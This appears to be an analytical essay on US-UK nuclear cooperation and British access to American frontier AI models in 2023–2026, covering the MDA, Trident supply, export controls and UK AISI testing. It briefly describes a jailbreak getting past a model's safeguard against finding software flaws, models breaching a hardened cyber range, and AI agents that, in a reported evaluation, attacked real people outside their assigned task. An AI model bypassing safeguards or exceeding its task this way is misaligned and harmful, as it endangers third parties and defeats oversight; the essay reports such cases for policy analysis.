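The Polaris Sales Agreement, signed in April 1963, contains a stronger promise than anything in the MDA. As the 1987 minute quotes it, the United States must provide missiles, equipment and support in such quantities as Britain "may from time to time require". Britain sets the quantity, but the two governments must agree on configurations and timetables. National project officers report on progress every year, so each government can check that the other is doing its part.

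According to the minute, these obligations were as tight as Britain could reasonably expect, and Britain did appreciably better under the agreement than it would have under the normal American rules for foreign arms sales.

Britain's first Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968. The US Navy retired its last Polaris submarines in the early 1980s as it moved to newer missiles, so Britain had to maintain a missile the Americans no longer used. In September 1980 the two governments agreed to extend the Polaris Sales Agreement to cover Trident, the successor to Polaris. Two years later Britain switched its order from the first version of Trident to the second, the D5, largely because the US Navy was about to do the same. The D5 cost more, but ordering it meant Britain would not again have to maintain a missile the Americans had retired.

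The supply arrangement also became closer. Britain has the right to a number of D5 missiles but draws them from a stock shared with the US Navy at Kings Bay, Georgia, where Lockheed Martin maintains them. British submarines collect the missiles there and carry them to Scotland, where British staff fit the warheads. Hansard's *Mutual defence agreement* lists four separate joint groups for Trident, which work under the sales agreement instead of the MDA. The government has withheld the details of what they do.

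### Independent in use, dependent in supply

British governments call the deterrent operationally independent, meaning that Britain can decide to use it and carry out the decision alone, even though another country supplies and supports it. As far as anyone outside government can tell, this is true. Only the prime minister can authorise a launch, the order reaches the submarine through British communications, and a British crew carries it out. The missile navigates using its own instruments and a star sighting, so it does not need American satellites. Nobody has produced evidence that the United States could stop a British submarine at sea from firing.

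The *United Kingdom Nuclear Overview* from NTI, an American foundation that works on nuclear risks, describes the British idea of a second centre of decision-making. Moscow would have to take Britain's force into account even if it thought an American president would hold back. This works only if Britain can fire without American agreement, but Britain need not have made the missile.

Britain does not have independence of supply because it cannot sustain its nuclear force without American help. If that help stopped completely, some effects would appear sooner than others.

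| Part of the force | Who provides it | Effect of a complete American cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and order to fire | Britain | None |
| Submarine already on patrol | British submarine, American missiles | Still able to fire for the rest of the patrol |
| Missiles on the other submarines | Lockheed Martin maintains them in Georgia | Usable at first, less reliable as overhauls fall due |
| Existing warheads | Britain, with some American parts | Usable for years, but limited by ageing parts and tritium |
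| Replacement warhead | Britain, working closely with the American programme | Long delay and higher cost |
| Next class of submarines | Britain, with a missile compartment designed jointly | Delay, and possibly no missile to put in it |

Missiles would be the main problem, because Britain has no factory or workshop for them. The Trident Commission, a group of former ministers, diplomats and officers, estimated in 2014 that the British force would probably last for months rather than years without American cooperation. This is the best-known estimate, but it may be somewhat pessimistic. It assumes a complete break, and Britain might keep a few well-maintained missiles at sea for longer if it accepted more doubt about whether they would work. Britain has not built a long-range ballistic missile since it cancelled Blue Streak, so replacing the American supply would probably take well over a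 decade and a great deal of money, or help from France.

Because the decline would be slow, Britain could wait out a short quarrel. The worst of the Suez crisis lasted a few weeks, and a break of that length today would hardly affect the patrols, but one that lasted a whole presidential term could end them. American officials know this, so a threat to withdraw support would be serious long before they carried it out.

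Britain's reliance on American warhead parts has continued to grow. Salisbury CND's *Nuclear Information Service* (2024) reports that the United States sent Britain 955 non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons between 2020 and 2023. The count comes from a British watchdog group that opposes the weapons, but Article III bis provides for exactly this kind of transfer.

### The government's case

The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* argues that cooperation has let Britain "significantly reduce costs" while keeping an operationally independent deterrent. It presents the 2024 amendment as a way of securing that cooperation for the future.

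The cost argument is convincing if one accepts that Britain should have nuclear weapons. France, which got much less American help, had to develop its own submarine missiles. The memorandum doesn't give a figure for the saving or discuss what Britain would do if cooperation stopped. Operational independence means that Britain decides whether to use its weapons, but ministers tend to cite it as though it also meant that Britain didn't depend on the United States for supply.

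Critics overstate Britain's dependence. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's *We need an independent defence policy* (2017) calls the system "entirely dependent on the United States", both technically and politically. Norton-Taylor (2024), a journalist who has long covered British defence, wrote that the amendment made the arsenal "permanently dependent". The technical claim is close to right over ten years or more, but it is wrong on the day of a crisis, because a submarine at sea does not need American help to fire. Norton-Taylor's phrase also gives the amendment too much weight. Britain was just as dependent when the treaty had an expiry date, and it could still build its own missiles if a government chose to pay for them.

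Political dependence is harder to measure. A government that needs a favour every year may avoid quarrels it would otherwise have, and no document would record it. *What's behind the deepening US-UK nuclear weapon cooperation?*, by the nuclear policy research group BASIC, says that the agreement benefits both countries but also fixes an "uneven power structure" in law. This is slightly unfair to the text, since nearly every clause now applies equally to both countries. The inequality exists because Britain needs the exchange far more than the United States does.

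### Secrecy and accountability

Parliament has rarely discussed the agreement. In 1994 ministers tried to avoid a debate on the renewal, but Labour backbenchers forced one by an obscure procedure. According to Chamberlain and colleagues, the debate ran from 1.56 to 3.15 in the morning on 15 December. Ten years later Peter Hain, the leader of the House of Commons, wrote to Simpson that the issues "fully merit the scrutiny" he was asking for, but would not promise time for it. The government also declined to give campaigners an official copy of the treaty as amended, so Butler published a version assembled from American sources.

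Campaigners and ministers disagreed about whether Parliament had a right to vote. By convention, only treaties with direct financial effects need its approval. Chamberlain and colleagues argued that the MDA affects revenue and therefore needs Parliament's assent. A Foreign Office minister, Baroness Symons, replied that it involves no financial commitment and does not oblige Britain to buy anything. She was right about the text, which makes every purchase depend on a further agreement. But Britain spends money on what the treaty makes possible, and Parliament sees little of how that money is spent.

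Since 2010 a statute has given MPs somewhat more power over treaties. The House of Commons can repeatedly vote against a treaty, which could block it indefinitely, as CND's *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* explains. If only the Lords object, ministers need only publish their reasons for going ahead. However, the government does not have to provide time for a debate, so opponents in the Commons may never get the chance to vote. In 2014 Jeremy Corbyn, then a backbench MP, complained that if Congress could debate the renewal, the Commons should be able to as well, as CND's *Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024) records. UK Parliament's *Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024), a motion protesting against the agreement's permanent extension, attracted 27 signatures.

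The Lords committee that examined the amendment broadly supported it, but regretted having too little time to take evidence and noted that Congress would examine the text more closely than Parliament could. It was also concerned that without renewals Parliament would no longer look at the agreement periodically, and it asked the government to report on it every ten years. The committee's outgoing chair, opening a debate in March 2026, quoted a witness who called the whole system of treaty scrutiny "weak and insufficient" (Hansard's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster* (2026)).

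Judging by the 1994 debate, the expiry date did little to hold ministers to account. But it made them publish something and answer questions every ten years, and much of what outsiders know about the working groups and visits comes from questions MPs asked during the 2004 renewal. A report every ten years would replace this source of information with almost no harm to security.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

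Britain and the United States are both parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Article I forbids them to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient. Article VI obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The British government's legal defence of the MDA rests on Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars the United States from transferring nuclear weapons or control over them. The Ministry of Defence points out that the MDA does not provide for such transfers, and Article V of the MDA rules them out. Missiles are not nuclear weapons in this sense, and Britain makes its own warheads. Some critics find it odd that the United States can supply nearly everything around the warhead and still comply, but the treaty's wording supports the government.

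The critics have a better argument under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2004 two lawyers, Rabinder Singh and Christine Chinkin, advised that it was "strongly arguable" that renewing the MDA would breach the treaty. Both governments have promised to work towards disarmament, yet under the MDA they exchange information to improve each other's weapons, and since 2024 the article on weapon materials and parts has had no end date either. The British government can reply that Article VI requires negotiations and sets no deadline, and that Britain cut its arsenal substantially after the Cold War while the MDA was in force. However, in 2021 it raised the ceiling on its warhead numbers, which weakened that reply.

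No court has ruled on the question, and "strongly arguable" implies that the other side also has a case. In its 2024 memorandum, the Ministry of Defence says the cooperation is consistent with Britain's obligations but explains only why no weapons are transferred.

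## British access to American frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

The Mutual Defence Agreement is a treaty, though it leaves much to American discretion. No comparable treaty covers frontier AI. British officials test American models early because the companies allow it, under arrangements that do not oblige anyone to supply a model. Between June and October 2026 the US government interrupted this access twice, first with a legal order and then with a request to two companies. It reportedly dropped each measure within about three weeks after the news broke.

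### What the arrangements commit anyone to

At the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies made the first promises of access, agreeing that governments could help test their models before release. Britain set up UK AISI the same year. UK AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry and not a regulator with its own legal powers. It receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers, according to The Indian Express, so a company could stop sending them without breaking the law.

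Pre-deployment access gives testers time to examine a model before its release, and often a different version of it. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block others. Testers want to know what a model could do for someone who got past these safeguards, so the developer may remove them for the test. Because that version is not for sale, UK AISI could not make up for lost access by subscribing to the public model after its release.

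In April 2024 the two governments added an agreement between their institutes, then both called AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI summarises the agreement's aims as joint testing of advanced models, sharing research and model access, and moving expert staff between the two. It was a memorandum of understanding, the form governments use to avoid creating legal duties. Under it, the institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet later that year and then OpenAI's o1 before release. But the American institute also depended on voluntary agreements with the companies, so it could share only the access they gave it, and only if they were willing for Britain to have it too.

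The third document is the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the two governments signed at Chequers on 18 September 2025. It covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. One clause in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* concerns the two institutes, by then renamed UK AISI and CAISI. They are to work on best practice in measurement and standards for AI models, improve understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. Unlike the 2024 agreement, the clause does not mention sharing access to models, an omission that matters to Britain. The governments left existing agreements unaltered, so the 2024 promise, whatever its value, still stood.

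The memorandum does not create "any legally binding obligations" or commit either side to spend money. Either side can end it by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless both agree on another date. Cooperation has to stay within each country's laws, as it did under the modus vivendi of 1948.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Legal force | How one side can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' agreements with UK AISI, from 2023 | Testing models before release | Voluntary for the company | The company stops sending models |
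| Agreement between the institutes, April 2024 | Joint testing, research, model access, staff exchanges | A memorandum without legal duties | Either institute stops taking part |
| AI clause of the Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | Standards, understanding of model capabilities, staff exchanges | Expressly not binding | Written notice, normally 180 days |

### The stalled Technology Prosperity Deal

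The memorandum may never have taken effect, because it becomes operative only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. That progress soon stopped, and by mid-December 2025 newspapers reported that Washington had suspended the technology deal. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) lists the disputes as British rules on American farm products, online safety law and digital taxes.

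The tax dispute concerns Britain's Digital Services Tax, which takes 2% of what search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to firms with revenues above £500 million worldwide and £25 million from British users, and most of those firms are American. President Trump has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. Kirkwood cites a Financial Times report that talks on the technology deal restarted in February 2026, but at the end of October she still described the deal's revival as partial and its future as uncertain. By then companies had abandoned some of the £31 billion of investment they had announced alongside the deal. The government of Andy Burnham, who replaced Sir Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026, has said it will discuss the tax with Washington, and campaigners fear it will give the tax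 up.

The deal's troubles seem to have had little effect on testing. In April 2026, while the deal was stalled, UK AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners because of its hacking capabilities. So access did not require a formal partnership between the institutes. The deal's wording could still hurt Britain later, because it makes an exchange of AI testers wait until a dispute over food standards and taxes is settled.

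### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to let the federal government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the order expressly created no licensing or approval requirement. Anthropic gave the government a preview of its next model and released it in two forms on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards against misuse in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5, for trusted partners only, was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted.

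Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, reports that the directive reached the company at 5.21 in the afternoon and calls it the first export control aimed at specific AI models. HSF Kramer adds that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

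The Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular product by writing to a single company, without first publishing a general rule. HSF Kramer sees the June directive as consistent with the growing use of such letters. The law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which is why the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A law-firm note on Mondaq warned that companies might also have to check internal software that automatically passed requests to the models, if foreign staff could use it. The order as Anthropic described it had no exception for allies, so it covered British government testers as well as British businesses.

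### Why Washington acted

The US government gave its reason mostly in private. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders*, Anthropic understood that officials believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from finding weaknesses in software. The company said it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and no details of the security concern. A US official confirmed the directive. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly raised the jailbreak with senior officials. The jailbreak involved asking the model to read a codebase and point out the flaws. Anthropic replied that rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would do the same, and that security staff routinely used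 the technique.

A senior official, speaking anonymously, gave the television channel Fox Business a less technical reason, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and saying that its conduct had damaged trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. After the June order, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, wrote that events kept proving his department right to have thrown Anthropic out.

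The jailbreak was probably a real concern, since a model that finds software flaws can help an attacker. But it would have worked as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and the order left Americans free to use both models. The government seems to have used an export control, which could restrict only foreigners, because it had no licensing system for AI models. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the order, arguing that it hampered the people who find and repair flaws.

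### Britain asks for an exemption

Starmer's government spent the following weekend pressing the White House to restore British access. One unnamed source close to Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of a special arrangement for Britain. This may not have been the official answer, but Britain never got an exemption.

Ministers' concerns went beyond testing. Hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the armed forces needed the most capable models for drones, defences against drones and cybersecurity. Britain had no comparable model of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. The government had set up a £500 million fund for British AI developers, far less than the leading American companies spend.

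Starmer was due to meet Trump days later at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains. Insiders quoted before the meeting correctly expected Trump to lift the order for everyone rather than make an exception for one country. Anthropic had already switched the models off worldwide, which made a British exemption less useful because the company would first have had to build a way to separate British users from other foreigners.

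### How the order ended

Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court. Its staff met Commerce Department officials and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, on 15 June. On 26 June the government allowed a small set of vetted users to use Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW describes them as American cybersecurity firms, so the first users to regain access were in the United States.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 began to return worldwide on 1 July. The department dropped its licence requirement in return for security commitments from Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Reuters saw the letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. DW reports that under its terms Anthropic agreed to look for and address security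 risks and to cooperate with the government on AI protocols. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote publicly of two weeks' work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

These terms bound Anthropic, but Britain had no part in the talks and gained no promise about the next model. During the ban, Anthropic also changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply. That change could make a future order worse for foreigners. In June the company's American customers lost the models too, and they had good reason to complain to their own government. A company that knows its users' nationalities could cut off only foreigners, and Washington would hear fewer complaints.

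### The request of September 2026

The second interruption was less formal. In early September Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, the successor to the restricted model, but did not give it to UK AISI. It said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible. UK AISI said in a published letter that, as Anthropic had made clear, no organisation outside the United States had the model. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic did not tell the institute why it had not been given access.

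On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Neither company would comment, and the White House did not respond. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, the day Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations in New York. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the report to mean that the institute would not get these models either. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

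A senior administration official, whom Politico did not name, said the government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official said the government was entitled to go first "because they're American companies" and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument has some force. A model that can find unknown flaws helps whoever has it first to repair or attack systems, and each new holder increases the risk of a leak. The argument is less convincing for UK AISI, which tests models to warn developers and defenders, and the British government uses much of the same software as the American government. The claim about existing policy is harder to assess. A rule that allies must wait their turn goes further than Executive Order 14409, which made American review voluntary and dealt with the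 federal government's own access.

Delay can defeat the purpose of pre-deployment testing even if the White House never refuses Britain access. If American officials used the full 30 days that the executive order allows and the company released the model the next day, British testers would get it at the same time as the public, too late to recommend a change before release.

The administration also did not have to issue an order. The companies were free to ignore the request, but export controls had just shut down two of Anthropic's models after it cooperated with a voluntary review. HSF Kramer had pointed out in the summer that the threat of sudden controls made the voluntary system risky to refuse. In June, Politico reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic could both guess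 that refusing might lead to new controls.

### The institute's own pause

American policy and a pause by UK AISI itself both held back British tests that month. In August the institute had reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people, outside their assigned task. It had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs they used it against real targets. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing the design of its tests.

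For several weeks, then, the institute could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 even if Anthropic had supplied it. It is therefore hard to say how much testing the White House request prevented. American officials could also have cited the incident as a reason to keep powerful models away from British testers. The official who spoke to Politico did not, and American companies had suffered similar incidents.

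### The reversal of October 2026

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without displeasing the White House. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

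Narayan confirmed the change in a speech in London soon afterwards. He said the government had been working closely with Washington to keep the institute's access to the most powerful models before release. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, the Telegraph attributed the change to Narayan's lobbying. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives. Neither explanation mentions a written commitment, and it is unclear whether American officials still expect to see each model first.

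Narayan named only one model that UK AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico reported that the White House request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing a Google model does not show that the request had lost its effect. Narayan also said that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models", which suggests it was testing others too. He did not say whether Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5.1.

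When Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan said that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was very confident that testing would go ahead. In the same speech, he said that two government pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible vulnerabilities. If the United States withheld its models, both testing and repairs to British government systems could therefore slow.

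### What remains in American law

The two interruptions ended when the Commerce Department lifted one order and the White House withdrew one request. The administration kept the powers it had used or could have used, so it could interrupt access again at short notice.

Export specialists told Reuters in June that the department's legal authority was shaky, because foreign customers use a model over the internet while the model itself stays on American computers, and a court might decide that nothing has been exported. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the June directive, saying that losing access had harmed its business. A ruling in its favour could limit this use of export controls, but it would not affect informal requests, which involve no order for a court to strike down.

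The administration has been adding obligations for developers. On 9 October its new AI task force said that companies must report security incidents involving their models to the US government. Neither that requirement nor Executive Order 14409 restricts foreign access. Officials imposed the 2026 limits on Britain using general powers or none at all and could lift them quickly, whereas after 1946 Britain had to wait for Congress to act.

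### UK AISI's tests since the reversal

On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest of its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where people or AI models can practise attacks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, The Last Ones, which imitated a small and weakly defended company. The designers had deliberately left a way through that range, but they left none in Zero Energy, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

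Zero Energy represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the set-up. Three separate Windows systems controlled the accounts for the corporate, management and research parts of the network. Staff with special privileges had a dedicated workstation, the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and security software watched each machine. The model began on a separate computer that could reach the network but had no login. Its goal was to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research part, which would give it control of that part. The testers gave it no further guidance.

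| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur gives the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and notes that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, on a range that had taken five months to build. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. Its head, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools,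 behaviour the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be inside the network from the start, so they did not have to break in through the outer machines. The network had no human defenders, and the testers had turned off one Windows protection for stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Zero Energy is also small and has no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. However, the models had no human help, and the institute thinks that better tools or a larger budget would improve their results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is generous for the router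 error at least, since the error made the models look better than they would have from the intended starting point. The institute plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up and told British organisations to review their risk assessments. He cautioned that it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. His comments came soon after hackers using AI disrupted the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions.

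The institute tested both models with their safeguards against cyberattacks disabled. Only OpenAI could have supplied them in that form, so it was cooperating closely with British testers, whatever it had done about the request in September. The publication date does not show that the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The institute has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and says it expects to test other companies' models.

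British testers need no American permission to study open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. UK AISI compared the hacking skills of open and closed models and found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If Washington cut off access completely, the institute could keep studying models that capable, but its warnings about the newest American models would come months late.

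## How far the nuclear precedents apply to frontier AI

In 1943, in 1946 and twice in 2026, the US government abruptly denied Britain technology it had been receiving or expected to receive.

| | January 1943 | August 1946 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Roosevelt, on the advice of the committee running the bomb project | Congress, with Truman's signature | The Commerce Department | The White House |
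| Instrument | An internal policy, set out in a memorandum by Conant | The McMahon Act | A letter to Anthropic under export control law | An unpublished request to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| What Britain lost | Information on plants and bomb design | Legal access to plant designs, weapon data and American nuclear material | All use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | UK AISI's early access to new models, confirmed only for Mythos 5.1 |
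| How long it lasted | About seven months | Nearly 12 years for weapon designs | 18 days | 17 days from the first press report, and possibly longer |
| What ended it | The Quebec Agreement, which restored only part of the exchange | A new law and the MDA | Security commitments from Anthropic | The White House dropped the request, reportedly after British lobbying |

Britain waited longest in the one case where only Congress could restore access. In the others, the president or his officials could restore it themselves, and they did so within months or weeks. The sample is small, and the order of June 2026 might have lasted longer if it had not also cut off Americans' access to the models.

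The Commerce Department's June letter was not aimed at Britain. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* gives the letter's legal grounds as a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies that matter to national security and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. But the department applied the restriction to all foreigners, as Congress had done in 1946 with the phrase "any foreign nation". Both times, Britain lost access because nobody had written an exception for it.

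### Would a statute or treaty protect British access?

An obvious response to 1946 is that Britain should put its access to American models into law. The case for this has three premises:

1. Informal American promises give way when Congress passes a conflicting law.
2. British access to frontier AI rests on informal promises.
3. A statute or treaty would hold where an informal promise would not.

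The McMahon Act supports the claim about promises, since it overrode everything Roosevelt and Truman had signed. The UKUSA intelligence exchange has lasted without a statute behind it, but Congress never passed a law that conflicted with it. An informal promise can last for decades if legislators leave the subject alone, and they are unlikely to leave frontier AI alone. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, cites polls in which large majorities of Americans support regulating AI. Kerry, a former acting secretary of commerce, wants Congress to replace the administration's "haphazard lurches" with a proper system for reviewing models, and he wants allies to take part in safety reviews. But once Congress takes up a bill, its members decide what goes into it, as the scientists who supported McMahon found out.

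British access rests on informal promises. The companies have good commercial reasons to keep theirs, but they cannot do so if their government forbids it. Formal regulations can disappear quickly too. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that a developer needs to run a model. The rule exempted companies from Britain and 17 other places from most of its restrictions. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule. Britain lost nothing at the time, because the restrictions went along with the exemption, but in June 2026 officials had no list of exempt allies to fall back on.

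The weakest premise is that a statute or treaty would hold. Under the MDA the United States promises to supply very little, and in the 1960s it cut back the exchange without breaking the treaty. A treaty on AI could guarantee even less, because the American government owned the weapon designs it shared in 1958 but owns none of the leading AI models. It could promise not to obstruct a company that wanted to share its models, but not that the company would supply anything.

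Even that promise would have been worth having in 2026, when the government caused both interruptions. Anthropic seems to have been a willing supplier in June. Key reports in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that the company's statement on the order mentioned working with UK AISI to test Fable 5.

A treaty also has to be easy to use. In 2007 Tony Blair and George W. Bush signed one that let approved British and American companies trade some military goods without individual licences. The Senate consented in 2010 and the treaty took effect in 2012, but few companies used it because the rules on who and what qualified were too complicated. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos within about five months, so a frontier AI treaty that took five years would take effect far too late for the models its negotiators had in mind.

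A smaller instrument already exists in the second letter that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 26 June, which exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department could exempt UK AISI in the same way with one signature. It could remove the institute just as easily, but Congress could write an exemption into law, which would be much simpler for one named public body than for a whole country. The institute is also a single customer with known staff, so a company could restore its access without working out which of its other users were British.

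### Should Britain trade its expertise while it can?

In 1942 Sir John Anderson called Britain's atomic knowledge a "dwindling asset" and urged Churchill to use it quickly. The same reasoning suggests that Britain should now trade its testing expertise, talent and research for secure access to American models. It assumes that these assets are losing value, that Americans want them now, and that a prompt deal would bring lasting benefits.

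Testing expertise does lose value, perhaps faster than atomic physics did. GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest cyber range, long before the institute expected any model to. But the institute mainly provides a service. It can build new ranges, much as codebreakers could keep supplying fresh decrypts, so its usefulness need not run out as a single discovery's does.

This reply holds only while Britain's testers can study the newest models. If Washington withheld those models for a year, the testers would lose the experience that makes their work valuable, and Britain would have less to offer in exchange for renewed access. British atomic scientists were in the same position by 1942.

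It is less clear how much Americans want what Britain can offer. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes UK AISI as the best-funded government AI body in the world. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has said Britain is well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But the United States has CAISI, and the White House was content in September to make British testers wait, which it probably would not have done if officials thought they needed British results.

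The companies may value the institute more than their government does, because they sell to people who distrust that government. Kerry was in office when Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance in 2013, and he recalls that foreign customers began looking for alternatives to American technology. A favourable test result from a foreign government could reassure such customers when approval from Washington could not.

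Talent and research are harder to trade because the British government does not control them. In 1943 it could send a team to Los Alamos as part of a wartime bargain. Today a researcher in London can take a job with an American company, and Google DeepMind's discoveries belong to Google. Much academic research is already public.

Ministers do control some assets, including what their cyber agencies know about real attacks and what the armed forces learn in operations. Ukraine has shown how a smaller country can trade such an asset. According to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), in August 2026 Ukraine gave Britain the first foreign access to its Avengers AI Labs, where British forces can train military AI on battlefield data, in return for research and technology. The fighting keeps producing new data, so the labs will have more to offer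 next year.

Trading promptly would not guarantee a lasting return either. Britain negotiated the 1948 modus vivendi at an excellent time but still got a poor bargain, because its own obligations were precise and the American ones were vague. Britain did better with the staged disclosures of 1958.

Testing suits that kind of exchange, because every new model needs a new test. But Britain could not credibly threaten to stop testing, since it needs the results for its own defence. It would do better to ask for something the Americans could easily grant, such as the right for UK AISI to test each model at the same time as CAISI. That would meet the stated security concern if the company gave both institutes the model under the same protections, and it would leave British testers time to recommend changes before release.

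### Does access return to those who build?

Macmillan's government believed that Britain had won back nuclear cooperation by building its own bombs. Some people draw the same lesson for AI, that Britain should develop frontier models and expect American cooperation to follow.

The nuclear record only partly supports the idea that an ally gains access by building its own capability. Britain waited years for help after its first bomb, and France did not get the same help. Capability was still necessary, because the 1958 law barred sharing designs with any ally that had no bomb. But that was one law about one technology, and it doesn't show whether Congress uses the same rule elsewhere.

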